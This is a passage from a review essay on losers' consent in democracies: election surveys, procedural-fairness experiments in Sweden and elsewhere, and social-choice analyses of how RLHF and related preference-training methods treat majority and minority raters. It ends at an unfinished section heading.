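The largest recent study of satisfaction, Dawson's (2026) *The development of the winner-loser gap* from the University of Gothenburg, combined 1.24 million survey responses from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024. About 934,000 of these came from people who could be classed as winners or losers. The average gap between the two groups grew from 5.5 to 10.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Winners' satisfaction stayed fairly stable while losers' satisfaction fell, until losers were barely more satisfied than people who had not voted.

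Dawson attributes 27% of the growth to declining democratic institutions, measured by an index of free expression, free association, the right to vote and the quality of elections. His explanation is that people have more to lose from a defeat when fewer safeguards protect them from the winners. He found no clear contribution from rising polarization. The confidence interval for the 27% runs from 15% to 47%, and other changes that accompanied institutional decline could account for some of it. Still, his results suggest that basic safeguards may matter to losers even if the make-up of a coalition does not.

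The surveys did not follow the same individuals over time, so in a country where parties alternate in power, the losers of 2024 may include many of the winners of 2020. Trends also differ between countries. The gap grew by a similar amount in Poland and the United Kingdom, but in Poland the winners became more satisfied, while in the United Kingdom the losers became less satisfied.

People who support losing parties may have been less satisfied before the election, so a gap in satisfaction does not prove that losing causes dissatisfaction. A surprise coalition in New Zealand offers a better test. The National Party won the most seats in the 2017 election and expected to govern, but on 19 October the smaller New Zealand First party chose to join Labour instead. The announcement came in the middle of a survey, with 1,019 people interviewed before it and 789 after. *Winners' Restraint or Affective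 Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) found that National voters interviewed after the announcement were 0.30 points less satisfied on a five-point scale than those interviewed before it, while Labour voters were no more satisfied.

*Is there really a Winner-Loser Gap in Satisfaction with Democracy?*, a 2022 conference paper, used the same method in several elections with uncertain coalition talks and found little support for a substantial effect of winning or losing. The gap is well established, but it is still unclear how much of it results from losing. It also seems to persist. Loveless (2020), in *When You Win, Nothing Hurts*, examined 92 elections in 27 European countries and found that the gap lasted almost five years.

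### Winners' restraint

Losers have more reason to accept defeat if the winners will not use their power to crush them. Political scientists use the term "winners' restraint" for the winning side's willingness to accept limits on what it may do with its victory. It is the counterpart of losers' consent and is especially important to a minority that cannot expect to win later.

Tomic and colleagues compared election winners and losers using surveys from 35 elections in 30 countries between 2016 and 2021. Respondents rated their agreement that the will of the majority should always prevail, even over minority rights, and that a strong leader is good for a country even if that leader bends the rules to get things done. Winners agreed with both statements slightly more than losers did, by about 0.06 points on a five-point scale after controlling for the size of the respondent's party. The gap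 in satisfaction with democracy was 0.19 points with the same control and 0.33 without it.

People who strongly preferred their own party to its rivals showed a much larger winner-loser gap in satisfaction, of about half a point at the extreme. But their views on minority rights and rule-bending leaders depended no more on whether they had won than other people's did. In Chile, where a survey was also under way when Gabriel Boric won the 2021 presidential election, his voters' trust in government rose by 0.63 points on an 11-point scale. Neither his voters nor his opponent's changed their views on majority rule, minority rights or strong leaders.

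New Zealand was a partial exception. After Labour's unexpected success, its voters' support for a leader who bends the rules rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Tomic and colleagues also cite research from Turkey, Nigeria and the United Kingdom in which winners were more willing to let the executive expand its powers. Voting against one's own party to defend minority rights may also require a large sacrifice that supporting those rights in a survey does not.

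Winning an election barely changed people's views on minority rights, but on average neither winners nor losers strongly supported those rights. Across the 35 elections, the average response was almost exactly midway between agreeing and disagreeing that the majority should prevail over minority rights, and many people held views that could endanger a minority whether or not they had won.

Tomic and colleagues offer two explanations for winners' restraint. Citizens may sincerely believe in democratic norms, or they may see limits on power as insurance for when they lose. The insurance motive depends on expecting power to change hands. A permanent majority doesn't expect that, so the minority would have to rely on the majority's principles or on protections that the majority cannot remove.

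### Losing leaders and the step to refusal

Tomic and colleagues, like Blais and colleagues, warn against reading the satisfaction gap as a lack of consent, since some disappointment is inevitable in any democracy. Losers rarely refuse to accept a result, and surveys of voters' attitudes miss much of what causes refusal, including the behaviour of party leaders.

On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's victory. On 8 January 2023, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, who had lost Brazil's presidential election the previous October, stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in Brasília. Tens of millions of people had voted for each man, but only a few thousand took part in each attack, so disappointment at losing cannot by itself explain the violence.

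Both leaders had encouraged their supporters to distrust the vote. Bolsonaro had repeatedly attacked Brazil's voting machines. Trump claimed the election had been stolen and called supporters to Washington for the day of the certification, which gave them a shared grievance and a time and place to act on it. Schäfer and Wenker recall in *Losers' dissent* that before the 2016 election, Trump had said he would "totally accept" the result "if I win". Using surveys from many countries and panels that followed voters in Germany and the Netherlands, they found that losing reduced satisfaction with democracy more among people with more populist views. Such voters may be especially receptive to a leader who tells them a defeat proves the system is corrupt.

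Blais and colleagues suggest that hostility to the other side may have drawn the crowds in Washington and Brasília as much as loyalty to the defeated candidate did. They are extrapolating from Germans' answers about hypothetical coalitions to two presidential systems, and nobody asked the rioters the same questions.

The disputed American election of 2000 ended differently. Anderson and Mendes note that protests faded soon after the Supreme Court's ruling settled the contest in George W. Bush's favour. They contrast this with Peru in the same year, where the opposition candidate Alejandro Toledo rejected the official result and urged a boycott of the second round, and several people later died in riots. They attribute the difference to Americans' longer experience of democracy. But Americans had two more decades of it by 2021, when the Capitol was attacked. The conduct of the losing candidates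 fits all three cases better. Al Gore conceded the day after the ruling, while Toledo and Trump refused to accept the results. Toledo had stronger grounds, since many people suspected that the Peruvian vote was rigged.

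## Experiments on accepting unwelcome group decisions

Elections differ in too many ways to show whether losers accept defeat because they consider the procedure fair. In an experiment, researchers can vary who decides, how they decide and what the decision is, and compare people's reactions. Humans made all the decisions in this research, unlike in newer experiments on algorithms.

### The case for fair procedures

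The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind pioneered research on procedural fairness in the late 1980s, and political scientists later applied it to democratic decisions. In its strongest form, their thesis is that although everyone would rather win, losers who think a decision was fair will accept it and feel obliged to comply, even when complying leaves them somewhat worse off. If so, an authority could keep everyone's cooperation without pleasing everyone, and a majority could get a persistent minority to accept defeat without making substantive concessions.

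According to the thesis, people infer from a fair hearing that the authority respects them and can be trusted, which helps when they cannot easily judge whether its decision was right. Researchers have concentrated on three qualities: voice (a chance to give one's opinion before the decision), consistency (an absence of bias) and dignity (respectful treatment). Voice can make people think better of a procedure even if they have no power over the result. The psychologist Robert MacCoun thought the preference for fair procedures was so strong that authorities could exploit it.

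The early evidence came mostly from decisions about individuals, and few studies tested experimentally whether changing a procedure affects acceptance of the decision. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, surveyed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 in which researchers had experimentally changed the procedure. Three of those 52 measured whether people accepted the decision. The other 448 articles were observational, so they could show that people who call a procedure fair react better to the result, but not that a fairer procedure would change anyone's reaction.

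### Twenty-seven experiments in Sweden

Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 experiments. In 18 of them, participants read about a decision and imagined that it affected them. They first said what they wanted, for instance whether schools in their municipality should ban religious symbols, and then learned who had decided and what the decision was. The other nine took place in high schools. The researchers gave each class an average of about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. Some classes voted directly on how to use the money, while in others representatives or an expert decided.

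Afterwards participants rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision". Esaiasson and colleagues linked these answers in a causal diagram, in which the procedure affects how fair people feel it was, and felt fairness affects acceptance. The diagram also has arrows from outcome favourability to both acceptance and felt fairness, because getting their way may make people more willing to accept a decision and may also make the procedure look fairer. As a check, the researchers added an arrow from the procedure directly to acceptance.

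The first experiment compared a referendum on religious symbols with a decision by expert administrators. The participants were 312 adults, recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station. With every scale running from 0 to 1, the estimates were:

| Arrow in the diagram | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts → felt fairness | 0.285 |
| Getting one's way → felt fairness | 0.196 |
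| Felt fairness → acceptance | 0.378 |
| Getting one's way → acceptance, directly | 0.323 |
| Referendum instead of experts → acceptance, directly | −0.011 |

To find the total effect of getting one's way, one multiplies along the indirect route and adds the direct one:

$$0.196 \times 0.378 + 0.323 \approx 0.397$$

For the referendum, the same sum gives

$$0.285 \times 0.378 - 0.011 \approx 0.097$$

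On the original seven-point question, getting one's way was worth about 2.4 points and the referendum about 0.6.

### Why a procedure's effect shrinks

An authority can change how fair people think a procedure is only indirectly, for example by changing the procedure. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285 of the scale, and each unit of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378 of a unit, so the referendum raised acceptance through perceived fairness by only about 0.108. Some people did not think the referendum was much fairer, and some who did still rejected the result. On these estimates, even a reform that took someone from the bottom of the fairness scale to the top would have raised their acceptance by only 0.378, slightly less than giving them the result they wanted.

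Losing also makes people think worse of the procedure. In 25 of the 27 experiments, participants who got their way rated the procedure as fairer than those who didn't. Complaints about a procedure are therefore partly complaints about its result, and an authority that responds by reforming the procedure will satisfy people less than it expects.

The link from felt fairness to acceptance is the weakest part of the diagram. The researchers randomly assigned people to a procedure but could not randomly assign their feelings about it, and accepting a decision may lead people to describe the process as fair. Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that treating the influence as one-way is probably too simple. The estimate of the procedure's total effect does not depend on that assumption, because it compares people randomly assigned to different procedures.

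That total was usually small. Across the 27 experiments, the median effect on acceptance was about 0.04 for the procedure and 0.34 for getting the preferred outcome. The procedure had a statistically significant effect in seven experiments and the outcome in all 27. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as about twice the procedure's, but the gap is larger in most of their results. It rarely made a difference whether experts or elected representatives decided. The researchers also did not find that a good procedure helped losers more than winners, although the strongest form of the fairness thesis implies that it should.

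*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) reports two survey experiments on the general population. Respondents found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference to how acceptable they found it.

### Stakes, real and imagined

One objection to experiments with imaginary decisions is that participants have little to judge a decision by except whether they like it. The classroom experiments partly support this objection. When students only imagined a decision about money for their class, getting their way raised acceptance by 0.51 in one experiment and 0.53 in another. When classes used the same kinds of procedure to decide about real money, the effect was between 0.16 and 0.26. The effect in real decisions may also have been smaller because the losers had to go on sharing a classroom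 with the winners, and because few people would resent a donation to charity for long.

Procedure did not gain what outcome lost, though. In all nine experiments with real money, the outcome still had the larger effect. Some of the 27 experiments, with the later check on a national sample, show the range:

| Participants and decision | Procedures compared | Procedure → felt fairness | Procedure → acceptance | Getting one's way → acceptance |
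|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students, imagined class money | Vote or experts | 0.210 | −0.010 | 0.508 |
| 214 students, real class money | Vote or experts | 0.273 | −0.040 | 0.262 |
| 118 students, real class money | Expert decision with or without discussion first | 0.166 | 0.015 | 0.177 |
| 210 students, real class money | Neutral or biased vote | 0.102 | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| 1,001 adults, imagined local ban on begging | Referendum or council | 0.123 | 0.024 | 0.416 |

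Every procedure in the table changed how fair people thought the decision was, but only the biased vote had a significant effect on acceptance. In that case, the experimenters interfered on behalf of the side that had lost and made the class vote again. Students' fairness ratings did not account for more than half of the resulting drop in acceptance. So procedure matters when someone openly breaks the rules. The other experiments compared respectable ways of deciding, so Esaiasson and colleagues conclude only that a decent democratic government has little to gain from improving arrangements that are already decent.

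The begging experiment addressed two further doubts by using a random sample of Swedish adults instead of mostly students, and by focusing on a live national controversy. The researchers also asked whether people would follow or oppose the decision. On that question, the effect of holding a referendum fell to 0.004, compared with 0.377 for getting the preferred outcome.

Even the real money amounted to only about $14 a student, so none of these participants lost much. When the stakes are higher, the outcome probably matters even more relative to the procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues cite survey experiments by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist in Switzerland and the United States, in which the procedure made no difference when people cared about the issue. They also cite Linda Skitka's argument that fairness counts for little when someone has a strong moral conviction about the result.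 *Matter of Life or Death*, a survey experiment with 1,243 people in Finland, is slightly more hopeful. It asked about a parliamentary decision on euthanasia, an issue on which many people have such convictions. The outcome mattered most, but respondents also thought the process more legitimate when experts and citizens had taken part.

### Calling a decision fair and accepting it

Much of the disagreement in this research arises because studies measure different things. Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012), in *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, studied 215 students in 12 classes that had to choose between charity and an activity of their own. Either the class voted or the teacher decided, with or without a discussion beforehand. Voting and discussion each made the procedure seem more legitimate than a decision by the teacher alone, though adding discussion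 to a vote made no significant difference. The students responded to a sense of having influenced the process and gave no sign of valuing the process for producing better decisions.

These appear to be the 214 students in the table. The vote raised their opinion of the procedure but had no measurable effect on their willingness to accept the result, so a researcher who asked only about fairness would have considered the vote a success.

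Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, defend procedure using the fairness measure. In 12 experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, participants always rated a participatory process as fairer than a decision by representatives, even when the result went against them. Werner and Marien argue that this comparison matters most because representatives make most decisions now. The finding is a good reason to prefer participation and agrees with the arrow from procedure to felt fairness in Esaiasson and colleagues' diagram, but it doesn't show how far the losers would go along with the decision.

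Behaviour can diverge from attitudes even more. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* describes an experiment in participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. Participants came to see the government as more legitimate, and the change lasted, but on average they were no more likely to pay their taxes. Supporters of the governing party became more likely to pay, while other participants became less likely. IGC, a research centre that works on economic growth, reports that participation in Sierra Leone improved views of the government among both supporters and opponents of the mayor's party. Opponents may therefore think better of a government that consults them and still not pay their taxes.

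One laboratory experiment does link how a decision is made to how people behave afterwards. In *Disincentives from Redistribution*, Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran taxed participants' earnings from a task and redistributed the money. The tax discouraged work much less when participants had chosen it in a vote than when the experimenters imposed it. However, people who vote for a tax have partly got their way, so the result is better evidence about consent in general than about losers' consent.

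### People who took part and people who did not

The most encouraging evidence comes from participants in citizens' assemblies. *Losers’ Consent in a Deliberative Assembly* followed about 100 residents of Longueuil, a suburb of Montreal, through a weekend in June 2023. They heard from experts, talked in small groups and voted on four reforms to local elections: internet voting, compulsory voting, voting rights for permanent residents, and holding local and provincial elections together. They rejected compulsory voting and approved the rest.

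Of the 101 people who completed the final survey, 59 had lost at least one vote, including seven who had lost three. Two people were dissatisfied with how the assembly had run, and each had lost one vote. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated difference in satisfaction between losing every vote and losing none was 0.01. The researchers call this "precisely null", but with so few people the margin of error is about 0.17 in either direction, so a modest difference is possible. Satisfaction was lowest among those who lost the vote on permanent residents, which touched on immigration and provoked some emotion. Of those losers, 67% were still very satisfied.

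Losing hurt so little for several reasons. The participants had volunteered, received $250 each and were more interested in politics than most people in Quebec. The assembly had no power, so nobody had to live under a rule they had voted against. The survey also asked how well the weekend was run, which participants could rate highly while opposing the assembly's conclusions. Data from earlier assemblies on electoral reform in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands come closer to measuring acceptance. More than 80% of those on the losing side were satisfied with the decision itself, but they had worked together for months and grown attached to the institution.

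Most people affected by a citizens' assembly never attend it. Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly, a group of 100 randomly selected people who lived or worked in the country, made 56 recommendations. In *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, Paulis, Pilet and colleagues then surveyed 1,777 people outside the assembly about five of these, including a cut in livestock numbers, lower speed limits and higher taxes on fossil fuels. On average, respondents rated the acceptability of the government carrying them out at 4.0 out of 10.

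Agreement with the proposals explained most of the differences in acceptance between respondents. Each extra point of agreement went with 0.88 more points of acceptance. That figure is probably inflated, because someone who has just disagreed with a speed limit is unlikely to call its introduction acceptable a moment later. Respondents' opinion of citizens' assemblies made no clear difference overall, but those who disagreed with the proposals were more willing to see them carried out if they thought more highly of assemblies.

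The fairness thesis predicts this pattern, but Esaiasson and colleagues looked for it and did not find it. The difference in methods probably explains why. The researchers in Luxembourg compared people who already had different opinions of assemblies, whereas those in Sweden changed the procedure and measured the effect. People who think well of assemblies may also be more accommodating in ways that the Luxembourg study's controls for political interest and satisfaction with democracy did not capture. The Luxembourg result therefore shows which losers are most likely to consent, but it is weaker evidence that holding an assembly would persuade the others to do so.

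*The winner takes it all* (Marien and Kern, 2018) studied a real local referendum in Belgium that was open to a whole neighbourhood. It surveyed 1,049 people in that neighbourhood and a similar one without a referendum. Political support rose among the winners and did not fall significantly among the losers, although the issue was contentious. Neither involvement nor a sense of fairness explained the rise. This suggests that a vote can avoid alienating the losers even if it doesn't win them over.

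### Explanations, concessions and appeals

*Det är inte över förrän det är över* (de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023) reports two Swedish experiments on what authorities can also do for losers after a decision. The researchers told participants that their municipality was closing a school. In one experiment, 2,911 people read about the closure as local residents. In the other, 3,704 people imagined that their own children went to the school. The researchers varied whether officials told those affected directly or left it to the media, whether officials explained the benefits of the closure, and whether parents could help decide how to carry it out, for example by organising school transport.

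All three measures helped in the experiment where participants imagined being parents, even though these participants were harder to persuade from the start. The measures worked whether or not officials had consulted parents beforehand, so an authority that failed to consult them can still benefit from using the measures. De Fine Licht and colleagues measured acceptance of the decision together with acceptance of the process and trust in the officials. They warn that people reading a written story may react differently from a community that is losing its school.

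These findings are less at odds with Esaiasson and colleagues' than they seem. Telling parents that the closure will bring better teaching gives them a reason to dislike it less, and giving them a say over school transport changes what they get. Both measures improve the outcome, or people's view of it, as well as the procedure. Only the direct announcement leaves the substance of the decision unchanged. De Fine Licht and colleagues also recommend softening the consequences, for instance by making sure that a village that loses its school keeps a meeting place.

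The experiments did not include a formal appeal, in which someone else can overturn the decision. An appeal might increase acceptance more than an explanation does because it gives losers another chance to win. That chance would also make the effect hard to interpret, since people might value the hearing itself or simply the prospect of a different result. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow the people whose appeals failed.

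Losers may also be influenced by their own party's leaders. *How to be Gracious about Political Loss* (2022) reports three experiments with 4,700 Norwegians and Swedes on "good loser" messages, in which a leader of the respondent's own party reminds supporters of the rules of the game after a defeat. In one experiment, losers' fairness ratings were 0.93 points below winners' (*S.I. 3 Effects on losers*), and a general message raised losers' ratings by about as much. The effect was weaker in another experiment with 1,394 losers, where a general message raised ratings by 0.30 and one about the specific decision raised them by 0.27 (*S.I. 10 Effects on losers*). A leader who merely lamented the result still raised ratings by 0.22, so the wording may matter less than hearing from a familiar politician.

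In that experiment, the losers did not care whether the majority against them was slight or large, or whether the winners gloated. But Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond the Ballot* that the margin and the turnout both affected how legitimate Europeans considered a referendum. A large majority may have more effect on how the general public sees a decision than on whether the losers accept it.

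### Losing three times in a row

Surveys of voters have produced conflicting results on whether repeated defeats do more damage than a single one, partly because years pass between elections. Kern, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, avoided the delay by asking 2,146 Irish adults to vote in three mock referendums, on waiting times for divorce, a voting age of 16, and a passage in the constitution about women's life in the home. After each vote, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to be told that the majority had agreed or disagreed with them.

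With every loss, respondents became less willing to accept the decision and thought less of the procedure that produced it. After three losses, they also rated the political system as a whole as less legitimate. Much of the effect seems to have occurred because people who kept losing saw the procedure as less fair, even though it was the same for everyone. Kern and colleagues suggest that blaming the process protects losers' self-esteem. Even a scrupulously fair procedure may therefore look rigged to a minority that always loses. However, three imaginary defeats in one sitting are a mild test, and Kern and colleagues say they did not try to reproduce the systematic exclusion of a minority.

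People seem to want a say mainly so they can influence the outcome, which may explain why those who repeatedly lose also lose faith in having one. In *Outcomes or participation?* (2024), Engel, Mittone and Morreale had participants earn money in a laboratory and pay a 30% tax, which went to organisations from a list of ten. For a fee, participants could replace a random choice of recipient with a vote. The more influence they had, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Engel explains that most participants correctly expected the others to choose organisations that they themselves also liked. They were paying for influence mainly to steer the money, rather than because they valued the procedure itself. People who knew that the majority wanted something else would have had little reason to buy a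 vote, and might have done better with the random draw.

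## Mathematical results on approval training and minorities

People who expect to lose a vote may prefer a random draw, which gives them some chance of getting what they want. A model trained on pooled ratings can behave like a vote or like a draw. Researchers have worked out mathematically when each happens, mostly in simplified settings with a few possible outputs and raters whose preferences are fixed. In these settings, a model trained on the same ratings can produce the outputs a minority prefers in proportion to the minority's size or almost never, depending on how the developer processes the ratings.

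### How optimisation amplifies a majority

In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred output A and 40% preferred B, which put A ahead by 0.405 points. Weak optimisation left A at 60% of the model's replies, and stronger optimisation raised it to about 98%. Some researchers express optimisation strength as a penalty weight, which is $1/\beta$ in the earlier formula. The weights for these two results are 1 and 0.1, respectively.

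Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general result for two outputs. If a share $p$ of raters prefers output $y$ to the alternative, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight, the ideal trained model gives $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, p^{1/\lambda}$$

Developers reportedly tend to use weights between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80–20 split among raters becomes a split of 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the model's replies. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave A only 1% of the time in the 60–40 case, training with a weight of 0.1 would raise that to 37%. With a weight of 0.01, the trained model would give A almost every time, even from the same starting point.

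In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that RLHF with anonymous ratings has the same average effect on each person as drawing a rater at random for every question and following that rater's choice. B's supporters would then get their way 40% of the time.

The two results are compatible because they apply to different amounts of optimisation. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that chooses between two outputs with exactly the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. A penalty weight of 1 produces this behaviour when the starting model is neutral. They also show that if a developer multiplies the scores by ever larger factors, the model eventually always chooses the output with the higher score. Lowering the penalty weight from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the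 scores by ten.

At a weight of 1, the model resembles the weighted coin that Fearon thought two parties could toss instead of holding an election. At the weights developers typically use, it is close to winner-takes-all. In the earlier worked example, the losing party needed a 37% chance of winning later contests before it would accept a defeat. B's supporters would meet that threshold at a weight of 1, where their chance is 40%, but not at 0.1, where it is less than 2%. The comparison is loose, since a chatbot's reply matters far less than a term in government.

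Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the penalty, which both keeps the model close to its starting point and keeps its outputs varied. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, weights these two effects separately. If the starting model is neutral, setting the weight on variety to 1 restores the 60–40 split, whatever the other weight is. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the method performed best somewhere between standard training and full proportionality, because text quality fell as variety rose.

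They suggest that rating errors may be one reason. Raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the dataset they used, and researchers think much of this was random noise. Amplifying the majority would correct the mistake of the 40 people who chose B if they had misread the question, but it would silence them if they held different values. The developer cannot tell which of these happened from the comparisons alone.

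### Outputs that most raters would vote against

With three outputs, stronger optimisation no longer reliably helps the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank the outputs A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other outputs, which makes A a Condorcet winner. Yet if the developer fits scores to all the comparisons, B gets the highest score.

Halpern and colleagues explain why. If each output can have its own score and the raters compare every pair equally often, the scores rank the outputs in the same order as the Borda count. This voting rule gives an output one point each time a rater prefers it to another output:

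| Output | Points against A | Points against B | Points against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

The fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. From a neutral start with a penalty weight of 1, the trained model outputs B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. Lowering the weight to 0.1 raises B's share to 95%. Optimisation here amplifies the minority's first choice, so RLHF is not simply majority rule.

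B may well be the better outcome, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to pick a compromise that no group strongly objects to over an output that a narrow majority supports, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. In Blais and colleagues' German survey, dislike usually affected people's acceptance of a result more than liking did. If the same is true of AI systems, losers may find B easier to accept than A.

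The minority cannot rely on this protection because it depends on C. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tried the same example on a language model in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, with colours in place of letters. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an invented population, 60% of whom ranked blue first, red second and green third, while the rest ranked red first, green second and blue third. They used the comparisons to train Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. After RLHF, the model almost always answered red. When they left green out of the data, it almost always answered blue.

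Near-copies of an output can also change the winner. If the raters in the example compared four almost identical versions of A instead of one, and split evenly among them, each version would overtake B. Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. A developer can give less weight to outputs that resemble many others, but somebody has to decide what counts as resemblance.

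The random-rater result guarantees each person's total benefit over all the questions, but the three-output example also shows that a group can get much less than its share on any one of them. In that example, 60% of raters prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C. A model that follows the fitted scores picks A 42% of the time when given only A and B, and 78% of the time when given only A and C. The average over the two questions is 60%, as the result requires.

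### Voting standards that reward models fail

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, properties that a reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that an output every rater prefers to another gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices between pairs form a single ranking, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the scores follow it. The three-output example violates the majority axiom, because the majority's choices give the ranking A, B, C but the scores put B first.

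Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward model, which scores an output by a weighted sum of its features, can violate both axioms. This holds for the standard training method and for a broad family of related ones. The model could therefore score one output above another that every rater preferred.

This can happen because a real reward model learns one set of weights and applies it to every output, instead of learning a separate score for each. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows the problem with a single rater and a limit on the total size of the weights. Suppose the rater cares a great deal about accuracy and a little about politeness. One output is much more polite than the other two. Of those two, the rater prefers the one that is slightly more accurate and slightly less polite. Getting the large differences in politeness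 right improves the fit most, so training puts nearly all the available weight on politeness and ranks those two outputs in the wrong order. With several raters, no explicit limit is needed to produce this error, because their disagreements also keep the weights small.

More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks. They can restore Pareto optimality for linear models in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space evenly, but the majority axiom can still fail there. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that flexibility also creates a problem, because a model that distinguishes more outputs picks up more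 cycles, which no set of scores can fit. In a cycle, most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

Other ways of computing the scores satisfy both axioms. Ge and colleagues designed one such rule, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives another that uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. The failures therefore come from the usual method of fitting scores, not from combining people's preferences as such.

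It is unclear how much these failures matter in practice. The proofs establish that some set of raters produces them, but not how common such sets are, and large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem is more realistic when a developer trains on a few written principles and treats each as a voter. A response could then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still score higher.

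Meeting the axioms would do little for a persistent minority. Pareto optimality applies only when everyone agrees, and pairwise majority consistency requires the developer to follow the majority.

### When training does follow the majority

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if it breaks such basic standards. They answer that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair of outputs. They prove that if exactly one rater judges every pair, and each output can have its own score, the scores satisfy pairwise majority consistency and put any Condorcet winner first.

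The majority in this theorem is a majority of the recorded judgments on each pair. Here that is one person's opinion, which may not match the majority of the population. In the three-output example, A is the population's Condorcet winner. If the developer draws a new rater at random for each pair, A wins both of its comparisons and comes first 36% of the time, less often than B, which comes first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three judgments form a cycle and all the outputs tie.

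Xiao and colleagues concede that the good behaviour they found is largely a by-product of developers' efforts to save money. They recommend that when several people judge each pair, developers replace the votes with a single majority label before fitting the scores, as many already do. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win and puts A first in the example.

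The same 100 raters can therefore produce very different models. These are the results for the three-output example from a neutral start:

| What the developer does | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits scores to all the votes, penalty weight 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Fits scores to all the votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Fits scores to majority labels | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |
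| Follows the first choice of a randomly drawn rater | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Xiao and colleagues argue that a language model should ideally do what the last row describes. Their strictest standard divides raters into groups with consistent preferences and gives each group influence in proportion to its size. They prove that RLHF does not meet this standard in general. In the example, standard training at a weight of 1 produces C in 11% of the replies, even though nobody ranks C first.

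### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues want a model to respect majorities more consistently than RLHF does. They argue that when most people prefer an answer, the model should return it. Their proposal is the maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s that assigns each output a probability. Let $M(y, y')$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the share who prefer $y'$ to $y$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if, for every rival lottery $q$,

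$$\sum_{y,\,y'} p(y)\, M(y,y')\, q(y') \ge 0$$

In words, if someone draws one output from each lottery, raters on average prefer the output from $p$ at least as often as the one from $q$. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, so A appears 100% of the time in both worked examples, with or without C. When preferences form a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability over the outputs in the cycle.

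Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates this rule. This method trains a model to produce outputs that raters would prefer to those of any rival model. In their experiments, a method of this kind led Gemma to answer blue almost every time, as the majority wanted. When three equal groups had cyclic preferences, the model gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas RLHF arbitrarily settled on one colour.

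Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, among all rules that use only anonymous comparisons, maximal lotteries come closest to the highest possible total welfare in the worst case. But total welfare can be high even when some people lose a lot. Under maximal lotteries, a 51% majority that agrees on the best output gets its way completely, so if the same people form that majority every time, the other 49% never win.

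Xiao and colleagues object to this with an example of five voters who split three to two. If the model produces only the majority's choice, its output never reflects what the other two prefer. How serious that is depends on the question. If 40% of raters were wrong about a safe dose of a medicine, nobody would want the model to repeat their error in 40% of its replies. But Slocum and colleagues give the example of a question about the best way to reduce income inequality. If 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage and the model recommends it 99% of the time, users hear little of what the other 45% think.

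### Averaging people's moral preferences

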